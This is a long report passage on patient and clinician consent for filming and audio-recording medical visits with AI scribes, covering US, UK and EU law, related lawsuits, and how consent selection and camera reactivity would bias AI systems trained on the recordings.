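All these surveys are about scribes that record sound to write a note. Patients would probably be more reluctant to let a company keep video of them to train AI. At Bristol, 90% of the patients who agreed to recording also let other researchers use their data, but those patients had already accepted a camera and were sharing their data with university researchers rather than a technology company.

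### Age and ethnicity

Younger patients were more likely to refuse in both the Leicestershire study and *Refusal of videorecording*. The surveys about AI are less consistent. In California, 31% of patients aged 18 to 30 expected the scribe to make visits worse, compared with 18% of those over 50, but the younger group had only 64 people. At the fracture clinic, 8 of the 21 patients aged 60 or over preferred that doctors not use AI at all, compared with 4 of the 18 under 45 and none of the 15 in between. These groups are so small that the pattern could easily change in another clinic. A developer can't assume that either young or old patients will be missing from the recordings.

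Evidence on ethnicity is also mixed. *Consent rates for video-recording general practice consultations* (Neal, Ali and colleagues, 2004) covered 260 consecutive patients in nine surgeries. Of these, 77% agreed to filming, and the rates for white and south Asian patients did not differ significantly, even after allowing for age, sex and how well patients said they understood English. With 130 people in each group, the study was probably too small to detect a difference of less than about 15 percentage points.

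Those patients also had more language help than most, from the researcher and professional interpreters, which may be why no gap appeared. A clinic that gives everyone an English form could get a very different result.

*Documented patient consent for ambient video monitoring technologies in an academic hospital*, a 2026 study of inpatients in the United States, found that nearly everyone had a recorded acceptance, but Black patients had lower odds of accepting than white patients after adjustment for other characteristics. The hospital used the cameras to monitor inpatients, not to film consultations. The researchers relied on what staff had entered in the record and did not ask patients what they thought.

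In the same study, age made no difference to acceptance in the main analysis, but older patients were more likely to accept when the researchers counted only patients with a clear yes or no. Many older patients apparently had no usable answer, perhaps because they were too ill or confused to give one. Leaving them out could mislead a developer into concluding that older people were especially willing.

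### Patients whom nobody asks

Eligibility rules exclude some patients, such as people at Mayo who need an interpreter or have cognitive impairment. Brito's team plans to compare eligible patients who agree with those who refuse, by characteristics such as age, sex and race. This comparison is sensible, but it cannot detect the effect of the exclusions, because the excluded patients are in neither group.

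The results from Neal and colleagues suggest that unwillingness is not the main obstacle to recording patients who need an interpreter. At Penn, the team contacted three patients whose first language was not English, and two took part. This is encouraging, but three patients are too few to prove much.

The technology can also exclude patients. One New York doctor said that three-quarters of their patients spoke Spanish, which the scribe did not support. Another turned the scribe off for a patient with a heavy accent who asked whether it would understand him. The surveys of attitudes have the same gap, since Leiserowitz and colleagues sent their questionnaire only in English. As a result, we know least about how recording is viewed by the patients who are least likely to be recorded.

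Excluding people with cognitive impairment would undermine one use developers have in mind. Johnson and colleagues mention a team using visit data to predict mild cognitive impairment, partly from how people speak. Recordings made under the Mayo rules would contain few confirmed cases for training a model.

Karlsen and colleagues warn that researchers can exclude people from research by calling them "vulnerable", while believing that this protects them. They were able to include such people in their own projects. Intensive care patients on ventilators first agreed by nodding or giving another signal, then gave written consent after leaving the unit. In the study of children learning to have injections, parents and children over 12 signed consent forms. The projects had only ten and eight patients respectively, and each recording took far more staff time than a clinic could spare if it filmed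 every visit.

### Clinicians who refuse

Researchers know much less about clinicians who refuse, partly because those clinicians never enter the study. In published video studies, the share of GPs who did not take part ranged from 0 to 93%. At Mayo, only one of the 36 eligible clinicians did not take part. In New York, Lawrence and colleagues asked 34 clinicians who had already tried the scribe if researchers could watch them use it, and 18 agreed.

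Doctors' reasons for refusing probably affect what the recordings contain. Johnson and colleagues noticed no systematic pattern in who joined Observer, but they warn that fear of legal liability could keep some doctors away. Doctors who feel awkward with patients, or who often run late, may also be reluctant. If so, the recordings would show better communication than patients usually get, even if no doctor behaved differently on camera. This is a guess, because the studies seldom describe the doctors who refused.

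Clinicians who accept recording in principle can still leave it off for most patients. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, 100 doctors at Stanford used an AI scribe in 18% of 10,344 visits. The patients in those visits were slightly younger than the rest (median age 38 versus 41) and may have differed in ways the records do not show.

A doctor's refusal also removes far more visits than a patient's. One partner at the Bedford practice felt uncomfortable on camera and did not take part. The five doctors who took part averaged 127 consultations each during the study. If the sixth had about as many, that one refusal kept more consultations off camera than all 86 patient refusals.

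## What valid consent to continuous recording requires

A single signature is not valid consent to months of default recording, because patients cannot know in advance what they will need to discuss. They also need a chance to refuse at each visit, an easy way to stop the camera, and a chance to delete the recording once they know what is on it. Most laws require less, and some of these protections would make the recordings less complete or less natural.

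### Care, recording and AI training are separate decisions

Consent is valid when a person has the relevant information, understands it, is free to refuse and can later change their mind. A patient who shows a doctor a lump has agreed to an examination. Letting the clinic record it and letting a company train an AI system on the recording are separate decisions. An ambient scribe may give the patient a better note and a more attentive doctor, but training offers that patient almost no direct benefit, and the data could leak for as long as anyone keeps it.

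Clinics can easily merge these decisions. British Columbia's privacy commissioner, OIPC BC, warns that a scribe company may use patients' information for its own purposes, such as training its model, marketing or selling the data. A patient who agrees to "a tool that helps with my notes" has not agreed to any of those uses.

British family doctors faced many of the same consent questions when they videotaped consultations. Under older guidelines from the Royal College of General Practitioners for films made to assess doctors, patients must understand what the film is for, who will see it and how long it will be kept. Anyone who wants to use it for another purpose must ask the patient again. For example, a mother may let a trainee doctor and a trainer watch the film of her children's immunisation visit, but they need her permission again before showing it on a local course. By that standard,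 a clinic that recorded visits in 2025 to write notes would have to ask patients again before using the recordings to train a model in 2027.

### What American law requires

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main federal health privacy law, does not require a clinic to ask patients before turning on an AI scribe. It lets the clinic use their information for treatment, payment and running the clinic without asking. A scribe company can receive the audio on the same basis if it signs a contract limiting what it does with the data.

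A company that wants identifiable recordings for its own product usually needs an authorisation, a signed form that describes the information, who will receive it, the purpose and when the permission ends. The clinic generally cannot refuse to treat someone for not signing.

But HIPAA no longer applies to a recording once the clinic has properly de-identified it. To do this, the clinic can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates, full-face images and voice prints, and must not know that what remains could identify someone. Or it can have a qualified expert determine that the risk of identification is very small.

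Video is difficult to de-identify by either HIPAA method. Blurring a man's face does not hide his tattoo, his walk or his story about the bakery he owns. Voices are also difficult, because HIPAA's list of identifiers includes voice prints, measurements that identify a speaker, and anyone can calculate one from an ordinary recording. It is therefore sensible to alter the voices, as the Observer team does. Transcripts contain no faces or voices, and a scribe company whose contract allows it to de-identify them can then use them for training without asking patients.

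State recording laws vary and can be stricter. CHCANYS's *Summary of Research Related to Use of Ambient Intelligence Tools* (2025), written for community clinics in New York, describes New York as generally a "one-party consent" state, where the clinician's agreement to a sound recording is enough. California requires everyone's agreement. CTRC's *Ambient Listening AI Scribe Consent Guide* (2026), from a telehealth advice centre there, tells clinicians to get explicit consent from everybody in the room, which can be spoken. Few states specifically require clinicians to disclose ambient AI, according to JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine.

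University projects must usually also follow federal research rules, known as the Common Rule. Researchers must begin the consent process with the information that would most help a person decide, and tell participants whether others might later study their de-identified data without asking them again. An ethics board can waive consent only if the risk is minimal, the study would be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver would not harm participants' rights or welfare. A company improving its own AI scribe often falls outside these rules, so it may not need ethics approval even to train on a million transcripts.

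### What British and European rules require

The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, requires them to get consent before recording a patient for research or teaching. Patients must know that they can refuse, or withdraw consent during or right after the recording, without receiving worse care. The doctor must stop recording if the patient asks or if it is harming the consultation. The GMC accepts covert recording only in extreme cases, such as when it is the only way to protect someone from serious harm.

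Data protection law in Britain and the European Union uses "consent" in a narrower sense. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept in its own version, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and silence does not count. However, consent is only one of several legal grounds for using health data. Hospitals usually rely on another, such as the need to provide care, partly because patients who depend on a hospital may not be free to refuse. A hospital can therefore comply with the GDPR without asking for consent, but its doctors still need the patient's agreement before they film.

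In its 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, NHS England expects organisations to assess the data protection risks before using one and to be open with patients about it. British clinicians can generally assume that patients agree to have their information shared for their own care if the patients would expect this and have not objected. This implied consent does not cover training a supplier's model, because that is not part of the patient's care. The supplier would need explicit consent, special legal approval or data that no longer identify anyone. Replacing names with numbers is not enough to anonymise the data while the supplier still holds the key linking the two.

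### Why one signature is not enough

Some health systems combine a long-term agreement with a short reminder. According to Briefly's *Does AI belong in the exam room?*, UC San Diego Health requires written consent every year plus spoken consent. At Mayo, patients sign once, and again only if the protocol changes, but staff ask at each return visit whether they are still comfortable. A reminder is much better than a signature alone because it lets patients refuse when they know the reason for their visit.

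Consent given at the start of a visit does not cover topics that come up unexpectedly. Suppose a woman agrees to have a visit about her thyroid recorded. Ten minutes later, the doctor asks how she is sleeping, and she starts to talk about her husband's violence. She is unlikely to interrupt herself to ask about the camera.

The RCGP guidelines require staff to ask for consent again after the consultation. Staff should erase the tape if the patient refuses or they cannot get an answer, although the doctor may have a case for watching it first to learn from it. The guidelines acknowledge that visits ending in anger or distress are often invaluable for teaching, but put the patient's decision first.

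Patients also talk about people who are not in the room, and the RCGP gives the example of colleagues' drinking. Nobody asks those colleagues for consent, so the doctor responsible for the tape must decide whether to record over damaging passages. A doctor can do this for a few teaching films, but a clinic that records every visit would need software to find the passages, and the software could easily miss a colleague whom the patient identifies only by job.

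Companions in the room can consent for themselves. Mid-Atlantic Health Law Topics, a Maryland law firm's newsletter, advises that relatives and caregivers have the same right as patients to consent before a scribe records them. It adds that a sign in the exam room is probably not enough, because patients can easily miss it. The RCGP asks for less and would, at a minimum, let the patient sign for companions who agree to this. When recording is on by default and a relative arrives halfway through the visit, somebody has to stop the conversation to ask for their consent.

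Patients' dependence on the doctor is harder to remove. Brito's team uses non-clinical research staff to ask for consent, so patients do not have to refuse the doctor in person. But the staff ask in the exam room, just before the patient sees the doctor. The RCGP would prefer that patients be asked when they book the appointment, in words that do not assume they will agree.

Patients are free to refuse recording only if refusing does not put them at a disadvantage. A clinic with a camera in every room would need to offer those who refuse an unrecorded visit with the same doctor after the same wait. If the only unrecorded appointment is three weeks later, a patient with chest pain has no real choice.

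### Lawsuits over scribes

In the United States, several disputes about scribes have reached the courts. Most of what follows is allegation.

*Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025), a report for the San Diego broadcaster KPBS, describes a proposed class action against a large local health system. Sharp began using a scribe app called Abridge in April 2025. The plaintiff, Jose Saucedo, says he learned from his notes that a clinic had recorded his July appointment. The complaint alleges that the notes said he had been told about the recording and had consented, neither of which was true, and that the app inserted such statements automatically. When he contacted Sharp, it reportedly apologised and told him that the company might keep the audio for about a month.

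Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients, by the suit's estimate. ArcaMax reports that the suit cites damages of $5,000 per violation under California law, so one violation for each of 100,000 patients would come to $500 million. Saucedo also wants Sharp to amend his medical records, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Sharp has declined to comment on the pending case.

If software adds a statement of consent to the chart after every visit, as alleged, a developer who selects recordings by checking for that statement would include patients who were never asked. Researchers who use such charts to study refusals would also wrongly conclude that almost nobody refuses.

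Saucedo's lawyers argue that California requires written authorisation before a clinic shares identifiable medical information with an outside company. According to CTRC's guide, spoken consent is enough for using a scribe. Part of the disagreement comes from treating recording and sharing as one act, although different California laws cover them. A court may have to decide whether a scribe company counts as an outside company or as part of the clinic's own work.

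In April 2026 three patients sued Sutter Health and two related MemorialCare organisations in federal court in California. Their *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) challenges both the recording of visits and the transmission of conversations to third-party systems. According to The HIPAA Journal, the plaintiffs rely on state law and the federal Wiretap Act and want a court order requiring prior consent. HIPAA does not let patients sue. The law firm Alston & Bird says the case may be a sign of growing legal risk for health systems that use tools that record visits. O’Brien (2026), in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor’s office*, reports a similar claim under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law.

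A suit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio is more directly about AI training. In *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, Van Alstin reports the claim that Abridge used recordings of children's visits to improve its products. The complaint alleges that the hospital did not get proper consent from parents and in some cases did not tell them about the training. The parent who brought the case says nobody mentioned that Abridge's scribe was on. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations.

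In *Raphael v. Mantei*, a judge in Clark County, Washington, decided that a patient had no right to the recording of her visit. Gail Renee Raphael had seen her doctor by video in March 2026 while a scribe listened, and later sought the recording, according to Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?*. The judge considered the audio administrative, like a doctor's handwritten notes, according to the American Medical Association, which filed a brief supporting the clinic. The ruling was one of the first of its kind in the country, and because it came from a trial court, it does not bind other courts.

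The comparison with handwritten notes is not entirely convincing, because the audio contains everything the patient said, not only what the doctor chose to write down. A right to the audio might also lead clinics to delete it sooner, which would protect privacy. But patients who cannot hear a recording will find it hard to decide whether to have part of it deleted. It would also be odd if a clinic could withhold audio from the patient because it was only an administrative aid, while a company kept the same audio as training data.

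HIPAA gives patients access to records that clinicians use to make decisions about them. Law firms such as Thompson Coburn, in *Compliance Considerations and Practical Guidance for Deploying AI Scribes in Healthcare*, advise clinics to decide in advance whether scribe audio belongs to these records. A patient's right to hear the recording could otherwise depend on how quickly the doctor finishes the note, because a recording may become part of the records by default if a busy doctor puts the note off, according to McDermott's *All About AI Scribes*.

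### Kaiser's mental health clinicians

Staff cannot tell patients what they do not know themselves. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports on clinicians at Kaiser Permanente, which announced its use of Abridge in 2024. The clinicians must get patients' consent before recording a therapy session, but several said the request does not cover where Kaiser stores the recordings, how long it keeps them or who has access, partly because Kaiser has not told the clinicians.

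Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a clinical social worker who does not use the tool, said managers had answered her questions with little more than assurances that it complied with the law. She also said managers had recommended it to colleagues facing discipline over late notes, which she considers coercive. Another social worker, Ligia Pacheco, said a supervisor had called it unprofessional for a colleague to share personal beliefs about AI at work.

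These accounts come from a few people, and Marcucci-Morris represents staff in negotiations with Kaiser. In a press release, a Kaiser medical group's chief information officer said that the group had introduced the tool after careful review and testing, and that patients and doctors had received it well. His or her statement and the earlier accounts could both be true, since patients may like a tool without knowing where their recordings go.

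The accounts also show that clinicians' consent can be doubtful. A therapist who needs the scribe to keep up with her notes has a reason to hope patients say yes, and patients may sense this. She is also less likely to mention that she doesn't know who can listen.

### "Most people forget about it"

Mayo's recruitment script tells patients that the device records video and audio, "but most people forget about it after a few minutes". Patients hear this factual claim while deciding whether to take part.

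The Bedford questionnaires and the films of cancer visits give some support to the claim that people forget about the camera after a few minutes, but some people in the filmed family workshops stayed aware of it throughout. It is fair to say that many people forget about the camera, but the evidence doesn't establish how quickly. Brito's team is not checking the claim in its survey of patients.

Even if it is true, the sentence persuades more than it informs, because it implies that forgetting the camera is good for the patient. Forgetting is good for the researchers, who want natural behaviour. But a patient who forgets may reveal something they had meant to keep off the recording, so the same fact could equally be given as a warning.

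The sentence could also influence the results. A patient who has heard that most people forget the camera may feel odd about admitting discomfort, and may say afterwards that it made no difference. The sentence might also help some patients relax, and they would then forget the camera partly because of the script. Brito's team could test this by leaving the sentence out for a random half of patients and comparing how many in each group agree, how many ask for a pause and how they feel about the camera afterwards.

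The script never mentions AI. It describes a study of how patients and clinicians communicate, although the protocol's title refers to AI research and the team plans to train models that recognise emotions. The script is only an introduction, and interested patients then go through a consent form, which may explain more. But many people probably decide whether to take part during the introduction.

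The patient survey also promises that answers "will not be shared with anyone outside of the research team", but according to the protocol, other researchers may be able to obtain de-identified data on request. The team may consider de-identified answers no longer the patient's, but a patient could reasonably read the promise as covering them.

A more neutral script might be: "Some people forget about the camera and others stay aware of it. We will use the recording to train AI. If something comes up that you don't want recorded, tell us and we'll stop or delete the recording." More patients might refuse after hearing this, and those who agreed would better understand what they had agreed to.

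### Informing patients and measuring usual care

Fully informing patients makes them notice the camera more and gives them reasons to think about insurers, companies and future viewers just before they talk to the doctor. A project that informs patients properly may therefore record fewer of them, and those it records may be more guarded, as happened at the Bedford practice when it used forms.

Covert recording wrongs patients even if nobody watches the film. People who talk to a doctor behind a closed door have decided whom to tell, and a hidden camera takes that decision away. Nobody would refuse or react to a camera they didn't know about, but covert recording could still change the usual care it was meant to capture. Once patients learned that clinics sometimes recorded secretly, those with the most to hide would have a reason to keep quiet at every visit.

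Researchers can be more flexible about consent with clinicians than with patients. Doctors who agree to unannounced visits from standardised patients could also agree to let researchers use film from random days without telling them which days, while staff still ask every patient for consent. This would reduce doctors' reactivity without deceiving patients, though a patient might mention the camera and alert the doctor.

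In principle, patients could likewise agree to have some of their next ten visits recorded without knowing which. This would not deceive them, but they could no longer refuse to have a particular visit recorded because of its topic. They would also have good reason to treat all ten visits as recorded, so the researchers might gain little.

A better compromise is to explain everything that affects the patient's risk and leave out only the details of what researchers will count. Patients need to know who will see the film, whether a company will keep it and whether it will be used to train AI. They also need to know about Brito's plan to recognise emotions, since some would object to software judging whether they are sad. Researchers can leave out that they will measure how often the doctor looks at the screen, because knowing this might change how patients behave.

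### Opt-out recording, delayed consent and the right to pause

Under opt-out recording, the clinic records unless the patient objects. This brings in people who would never volunteer and keeps the conversation about cameras short. One precedent for opt-out use of health data is the European Health Data Space, a 2025 EU regulation that will, mostly from 2029, let approved users train algorithms on many kinds of health records unless patients opt out.

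But using an existing record is different from filming somebody undressing. An opt-out also protects only patients who notice the recording, understand it and feel able to object. Patients who cannot read the sign, or who are too ill to think about it, would stay in the data by default. Including them would make the dataset more representative, but that is a poor reason to record them without their agreement. In California, silence would not meet CTRC's standard of explicit consent. Opt-out is easier to defend for a scribe that deletes its audio once the note is finished than for film that a company keeps for training.

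Delayed consent means recording first and asking afterwards, before anyone watches. Patients would then know what they had said, so they would decide with better information than any form can give them in advance. They would also behave normally if they did not know about the recording. But the recording would then be covert, and deleting it later would not change that. It would probably also be illegal in states that require everyone's agreement to record.

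Asking for consent both before and after the visit, as in the RCGP's approach, keeps the main advantage of delayed consent without secrecy. It also increases consent selection, because patients are most likely to delete the visits in which they were most open. Suppose 10 of 100 recorded visits include frank talk about drinking. If five of those patients and two of the other 90 delete their recordings, the share of remaining visits with frank talk falls from 10% to 5.4%. A developer should accept this loss, and can at least count the deletions.

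The right to pause lets patients leave one topic out of the data and keep the rest of the visit. At Mayo, patients can pause or stop the recording at any time. But asking for a pause draws attention to the topic the patient is nervous about, including the attention of anyone who came with them, such as a husband. Clinicians can help by offering a pause before they ask about sex, drugs or violence, and by stopping the camera for intimate examinations without being asked, as the RCGP requires.

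A patient who drinks a bottle of wine every night but cannot pause the recording may say they drink "now and then", and the recording will look complete. Pausing leaves a gap in the data, which may worry developers, but they can at least see the gap. If the system logs when each pause began and ended, but not the topic, they can estimate how much conversation they have lost.

### Withdrawal after a model has been trained

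A model keeps what it learned from a recording even after the recording is deleted. Training slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers for each example, and no single number stores the information from one patient's visit. The surest way to remove a patient's influence is to retrain the model without that patient's data, which can be very expensive.

Developers can reduce the retraining needed when a patient withdraws if they plan for it before training. For example, they might divide the recordings into 20 parts, train a separate model on each and combine the models' answers. When a patient withdraws, they retrain only one model, on a twentieth of the data. But each model is trained on far fewer visits, so the combined system may be less accurate. Other methods try to remove the influence of particular examples from a finished model, but it is hard to prove that they worked.

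One ordinary visit among 100,000 will probably have little effect on the model. However, models sometimes memorise and repeat unusual passages, and a patient with a very rare disease may have told a story unusual enough for this to happen.

The law gives little help to patients who agreed and later regret it. Under HIPAA, they can revoke an authorisation, but this does not undo what others have already done in reliance on it. Federal guidance on research lets investigators keep analysing data they collected before a participant withdrew. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful, though patients can often have the recording itself erased unless this would seriously impair research.

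Regulators can order a developer that broke the rules to delete its model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete models built from users' photos. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board advised that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators may order developers to delete models they built unlawfully. If a health system cannot prove consent, a developer could therefore have to delete the whole model.

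If a patient withdraws, Brito's protocol excludes them from the final dataset unless they let the team keep their earlier data. This is a good rule for a dataset, but it works for a model only if the patient withdraws before training begins. A clinic could guarantee patients time to do this by waiting, say, 90 days before it releases any recording to developers.

De-identification makes withdrawal harder because nobody can find a patient's recording to delete once the clinic has destroyed the key that links recordings to names. Until then, whoever holds the key can still identify the recordings. The clinic could keep the key from the developers and tell patients when it will destroy it. Staff could explain the limits this way: "You can have your recording deleted until 1 March. After that we can't find it, or remove what the AI has learned from it."

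Such deadlines don't work well for children. A parent may agree to have a six-year-old's visits filmed, and developers may have used the recordings in several generations of models before the child is old enough to object. Leaving children out would protect them from this, but a system trained only on adults' visits would be much less useful in caring for children.

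## How the distortions would reach an AI system trained on recorded visits

How much harm filming does to an AI system depends mainly on what the system is for. Changed behaviour and missing patients would do little damage to a tool that summarises visits, but they would directly bias one that estimates how often patients drink heavily. No published study appears to have trained the same system on recorded and unrecorded care and compared the results. De Masi, Manzano and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is in the Room?*, warn that models trained on filmed emergencies "would encode performance rather than practice", but their position paper presents no new data. Estimates of the likely harm therefore have to rely on arithmetic and on research into other kinds of AI.

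### Splitting the error in two

An event such as a patient telling the doctor about heavy drinking either happens in a visit or does not. For a given visit, Y(1) equals 1 if the patient would tell the doctor with a camera recording, and 0 otherwise. Y(0) is defined the same way for the same visit without a camera recording. Nobody can observe both, because a visit happens only once. C equals 1 if the visit enters the dataset because everyone consented, and 0 if somebody refused or nobody asked.

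E stands for an average over visits, and a vertical bar means "among visits where". So E[Y(1) | C = 1] is the share of recorded visits in which the patient mentions heavy drinking, which a developer can count. E[Y(0)] is the share across all visits in usual care, which the developer would like to know. The difference between them is the total error:

E[Y(1) | C = 1] − E[Y(0)] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | C = 1] + (E[Y(0) | C = 1] − E[Y(0)])

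Subtracting E[Y(0) | C = 1] from the left side and adding it back gives the right side. That quantity is the share of consenting patients who would have mentioned heavy drinking without a camera. The term before the plus sign is reactivity, the average change the camera causes among consenting patients. The term in round brackets is consent selection, the difference between consenting patients and all patients when nobody is filming. The equation only rearranges quantities, so it holds for any behaviour and any numbers.

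Ung, VanderWeele and Dahabreh (2024), in *Generalizing and transporting causal inferences from randomized trials*, use similar notation for medical trials, where taking part can affect people's health in ways other than through the treatment they receive. They call this a trial engagement effect and give the Hawthorne effect as an example.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Out of 1,000 visits, 200 would contain a sensitive disclosure if nobody were filming. Patients refuse filming in 33% of those visits and in 10% of the others. In 16% of the filmed visits that would have contained a disclosure, the patient withholds it because of the camera.

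| | Visits with a disclosure | Visits without one | Share with a disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 200 | 800 | 20.0% |
| After refusals | 134 | 720 | 15.7% |
| As recorded | 113 | 741 | 13.2% |

The dataset shows 13% instead of 20%. Consent selection accounts for 4.3 percentage points of the error, and reactivity to being filmed accounts for 2.5. The percentages are close to results from the Bedford practice, where a third of patients with anxiety or depression refused filming and 16% of those who agreed felt less willing to raise embarrassing matters. But some patients who feel less willing may still speak up, so 16% may overestimate how many kept quiet.

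Reducing one distortion can increase the other. If staff persuaded all 146 refusers to take part, consent selection would disappear, but 66 of the new recruits would have something sensitive to say that they did not want to say on camera. If all 66 kept quiet, the recordings would contain 113 disclosures in 1,000 visits, or 11%, which is further from the true rate than before. Persuading the refusers improves the estimate only if at least 20 of the 66 speak freely.

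### Why more recordings do not help

Neither term in the equation depends on the number of recordings. With 50 recorded visits, a 95% confidence interval around 13% would run from about 4% to 23%, which includes the true figure of 20%. With 100,000 visits, the interval would run from 13.0% to 13.4%, which excludes the true figure, and the developer would be much more confident in an incorrect estimate.

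The statistician Xiao-Li Meng calls this the "Big Data Paradox". *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review, sets out Meng's formula for the error that selection causes in an average:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, and ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and having the outcome. In the example, f is 0.854, σ is 0.4 and ρ is −0.26, which gives the same error of −4.3 points. Recording ten times as many clinics in the same way does not change f, σ or ρ. In a random sample, ρ is close to zero and shrinks as the population grows.

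Meng also converts the error into the size of a random sample that would be equally inaccurate. With consent selection alone, the recordings in the example are about as accurate as a random sample of 86 visits, no matter how many recordings there are. With reactivity included, the equivalent sample falls to 34 visits. A very small survey that reached everyone it sampled and got honest answers would therefore be more accurate for this purpose than a hundred thousand recordings.

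Pollsters have seen the paradox in practice. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) compares a large survey with the results of the 2024 US presidential election in each state. In small samples, such as those from Vermont and Wyoming, the error in the estimate for Donald Trump stayed within the usual margin. In the biggest samples, from California and Texas, it was more than ten times the standard error. Matching the respondents to the population on known characteristics evidently did not remove the bias.

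### Summarising a visit

A scribe needs enough examples of frank conversation to learn from, but their proportion in the training data matters much less, so adding more recordings helps. In the worked example, 100,000 recordings would contain about 13,000 disclosures, compared with 20,000 in a representative set of the same size.

The remaining risk is that the missing conversations differ from the recorded ones, for example because they are more distressing or harder to follow. Machine-learning researchers call this mismatch between training and use a distribution shift. It would barely change an average accuracy score. Suppose a scribe summarises 98% of ordinary visits correctly but only 80% of visits with a disclosure. It would score 95.6% on the recorded visits and 94.4% in usual care, a difference few developers would notice. Developers should therefore report accuracy on sensitive visits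 separately.

They could also fill the gap with artificial conversations. *SIMAX* (2026) describes software that generated 3,388 simulated dialogues between clinicians and patients, with chosen personalities, accents and communication styles, to test programs that rate how clinicians communicate. A developer could generate any number of conversations about domestic violence this way without filming anybody. But those conversations would contain only what the developer thought to include, and a scribe most needs training on things that nobody expected a patient to say.

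### Estimating how often things happen

The whole error in a recorded rate affects any estimate based on it, and it carries over to predictions about individual patients. Suppose 20% of patients would disclose heavy drinking, and a certain blood result is four times as common among them as among the rest. A patient with that result would then have a 50% chance of disclosing. A system that had learned a disclosure rate of 13% would put that chance at 38%.

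Some uses depend heavily on data from people who are hard to record. Johnson and colleagues list predicting missed appointments among the possible uses of Observer. A patient who often misses appointments is less likely to be recorded, so a model trained on the recordings would have few such patients to learn from.

Comparisons between recorded visits can still be accurate when the rates themselves are wrong. Suppose patients mention heavy drinking in 30% of visits when the doctor asks a direct question and in 20% when she asks a vague one. If the camera lowers both rates by 4 percentage points, the recordings show 26% and 16%, and the difference is still 10 points. If the camera instead suppresses 16% of disclosures in both groups, the recordings show 25.2% and 16.8%. The difference shrinks to 8.4 points, but direct questions still produce 1.5 times as many disclosures as vague ones.

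Ung and colleagues prove that, under either kind of assumption, researchers can use trial data to work out a treatment's effect in usual care if they have measured the relevant differences between participants and other patients. The assumptions are harder to defend for recorded visits. A direct question may feel more threatening on camera than a vague one, which would change the comparison between them. Trials also assign treatments at random, whereas a doctor probably asks directly when she already suspects a problem.

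### Imitating clinicians

The closest studies of how a recording method affects a system that imitates people come from robotics. *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) describes the recording method as a filter between what a person would naturally do and what the dataset contains. For example, joysticks make it easy to move a robot arm in straight lines, so people using them move it that way more often. A camera in a consulting room similarly filters what patients and clinicians would naturally do.

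*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) measured how much a robot copies flaws in its training demonstrations. The team trained four versions of a system to move blocks, each on a set of 100 demonstrations. Pauses and detours, of the kind operators make when equipment is slow or awkward, appeared in 0%, 20%, 50% or 80% of each set. From the cleanest set to the worst, the average path in the demonstrations grew by 21.5 centimetres, and the robot's path grew by 19.4 centimetres. The robot reproduced 90% of the extra distance, but only 45% of the extra jerkiness.

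If conversation works in a similar way, an AI trained on filmed doctors would show less of their nervous hesitation but still copy things they do only for the recording, such as the Heidelberg student's comments "for the camera."

Another experiment in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* tested what a robot learns when the recording leaves out the reason for an action. The robot had to pick up a block with the nearer hand, but the block started outside its camera's view. When operators could see the block themselves and reached straight for it, the robot trained on those recordings chose the correct hand in 50% of trials, no better than chance. When operators made the robot look for the block first, it chose correctly in all 30 trials. The team argues that more data cannot make up for a missing cue.

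Recorded visits will often have such gaps. If a patient pauses the camera to talk about violence at home, and the recording resumes as the doctor writes down a helpline number, the recording will not show why the doctor did so. Similarly, a doctor who has known a patient for years may doubt that he drinks only "now and then" and order a liver test. The recording would show a reassuring answer followed by a test, and an AI system trained on it could learn that the answer does not matter or that doctors order liver tests at random.

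Errors that cancel out on average can still impair training. In a third experiment, the team altered the recorded positions of the robot's joints by fixed amounts. When the alterations were in opposite directions and averaged zero, the robot completed the precise part of the task in 20% of trials, compared with 63% after training on accurate data. Filming that makes some people talk more and others less, as it did with the Heidelberg students, might therefore impair training even if the average amount of talk doesn't change.

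These results come from a few tasks and one type of model, and controlling a robot arm is very different from holding a conversation. They are better evidence that a model trained by imitation can copy side effects of recording than of how much a medical AI would copy them.

### Reading emotion and illness

Johnson and colleagues suggest that a data scientist could use pitch, speaking rate, pauses and gait to score cognitive impairment. Such systems, like the emotion recognition that Brito plans, are vulnerable because being observed can alter the signals they use.

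*All eyes on you* found that people walked faster and took longer strides in front of a large group of researchers than when no one was watching. Faster walking is usually a sign of better health, so a patient who speeds up for an audience will look less impaired. The effect was greatest with the large group, and a single camera may well have a much smaller effect.

Stress can also change the voice. *Acoustic and prosodic speech features reflect physiological stress* compared a stressful task with a game that leaves the player out. The task produced a physical stress reaction and changed people's pitch and the length of their voiced sounds. The game made people feel worse but did not clearly change these features. *Acoustic speech features in social comparison* also found vocal changes when people faced negative evaluation, although everyone did the calmer task first, so the order of the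 tasks could have contributed. Neither study tested a camera in a clinic, but the results suggest that a patient who is mildly self-conscious on camera might sound normal, while one who is frightened of being judged might not.

A developer could perhaps correct for the camera's effect if it were the same for everyone. The problem would be more serious if filming affected people with an illness more than others. Anxious patients, for example, may react more strongly to being filmed, so a system meant to detect anxiety could learn to detect their reaction to the camera instead. It would then work well on other filmed patients but less well in clinics that don't film visits.

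AI systems do learn such shortcuts. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, tested five collections of speech that researchers use to study conditions such as depression and Parkinson's disease. They trained some classifiers on full recordings and others on only the parts without speech. The classifiers trained without speech often did as well or better, which suggests that they were using background noise or differences in equipment. In the clearest case, a classifier used only the parts without speech to identify where a recording was made, with a score of 0.89 out of 1.

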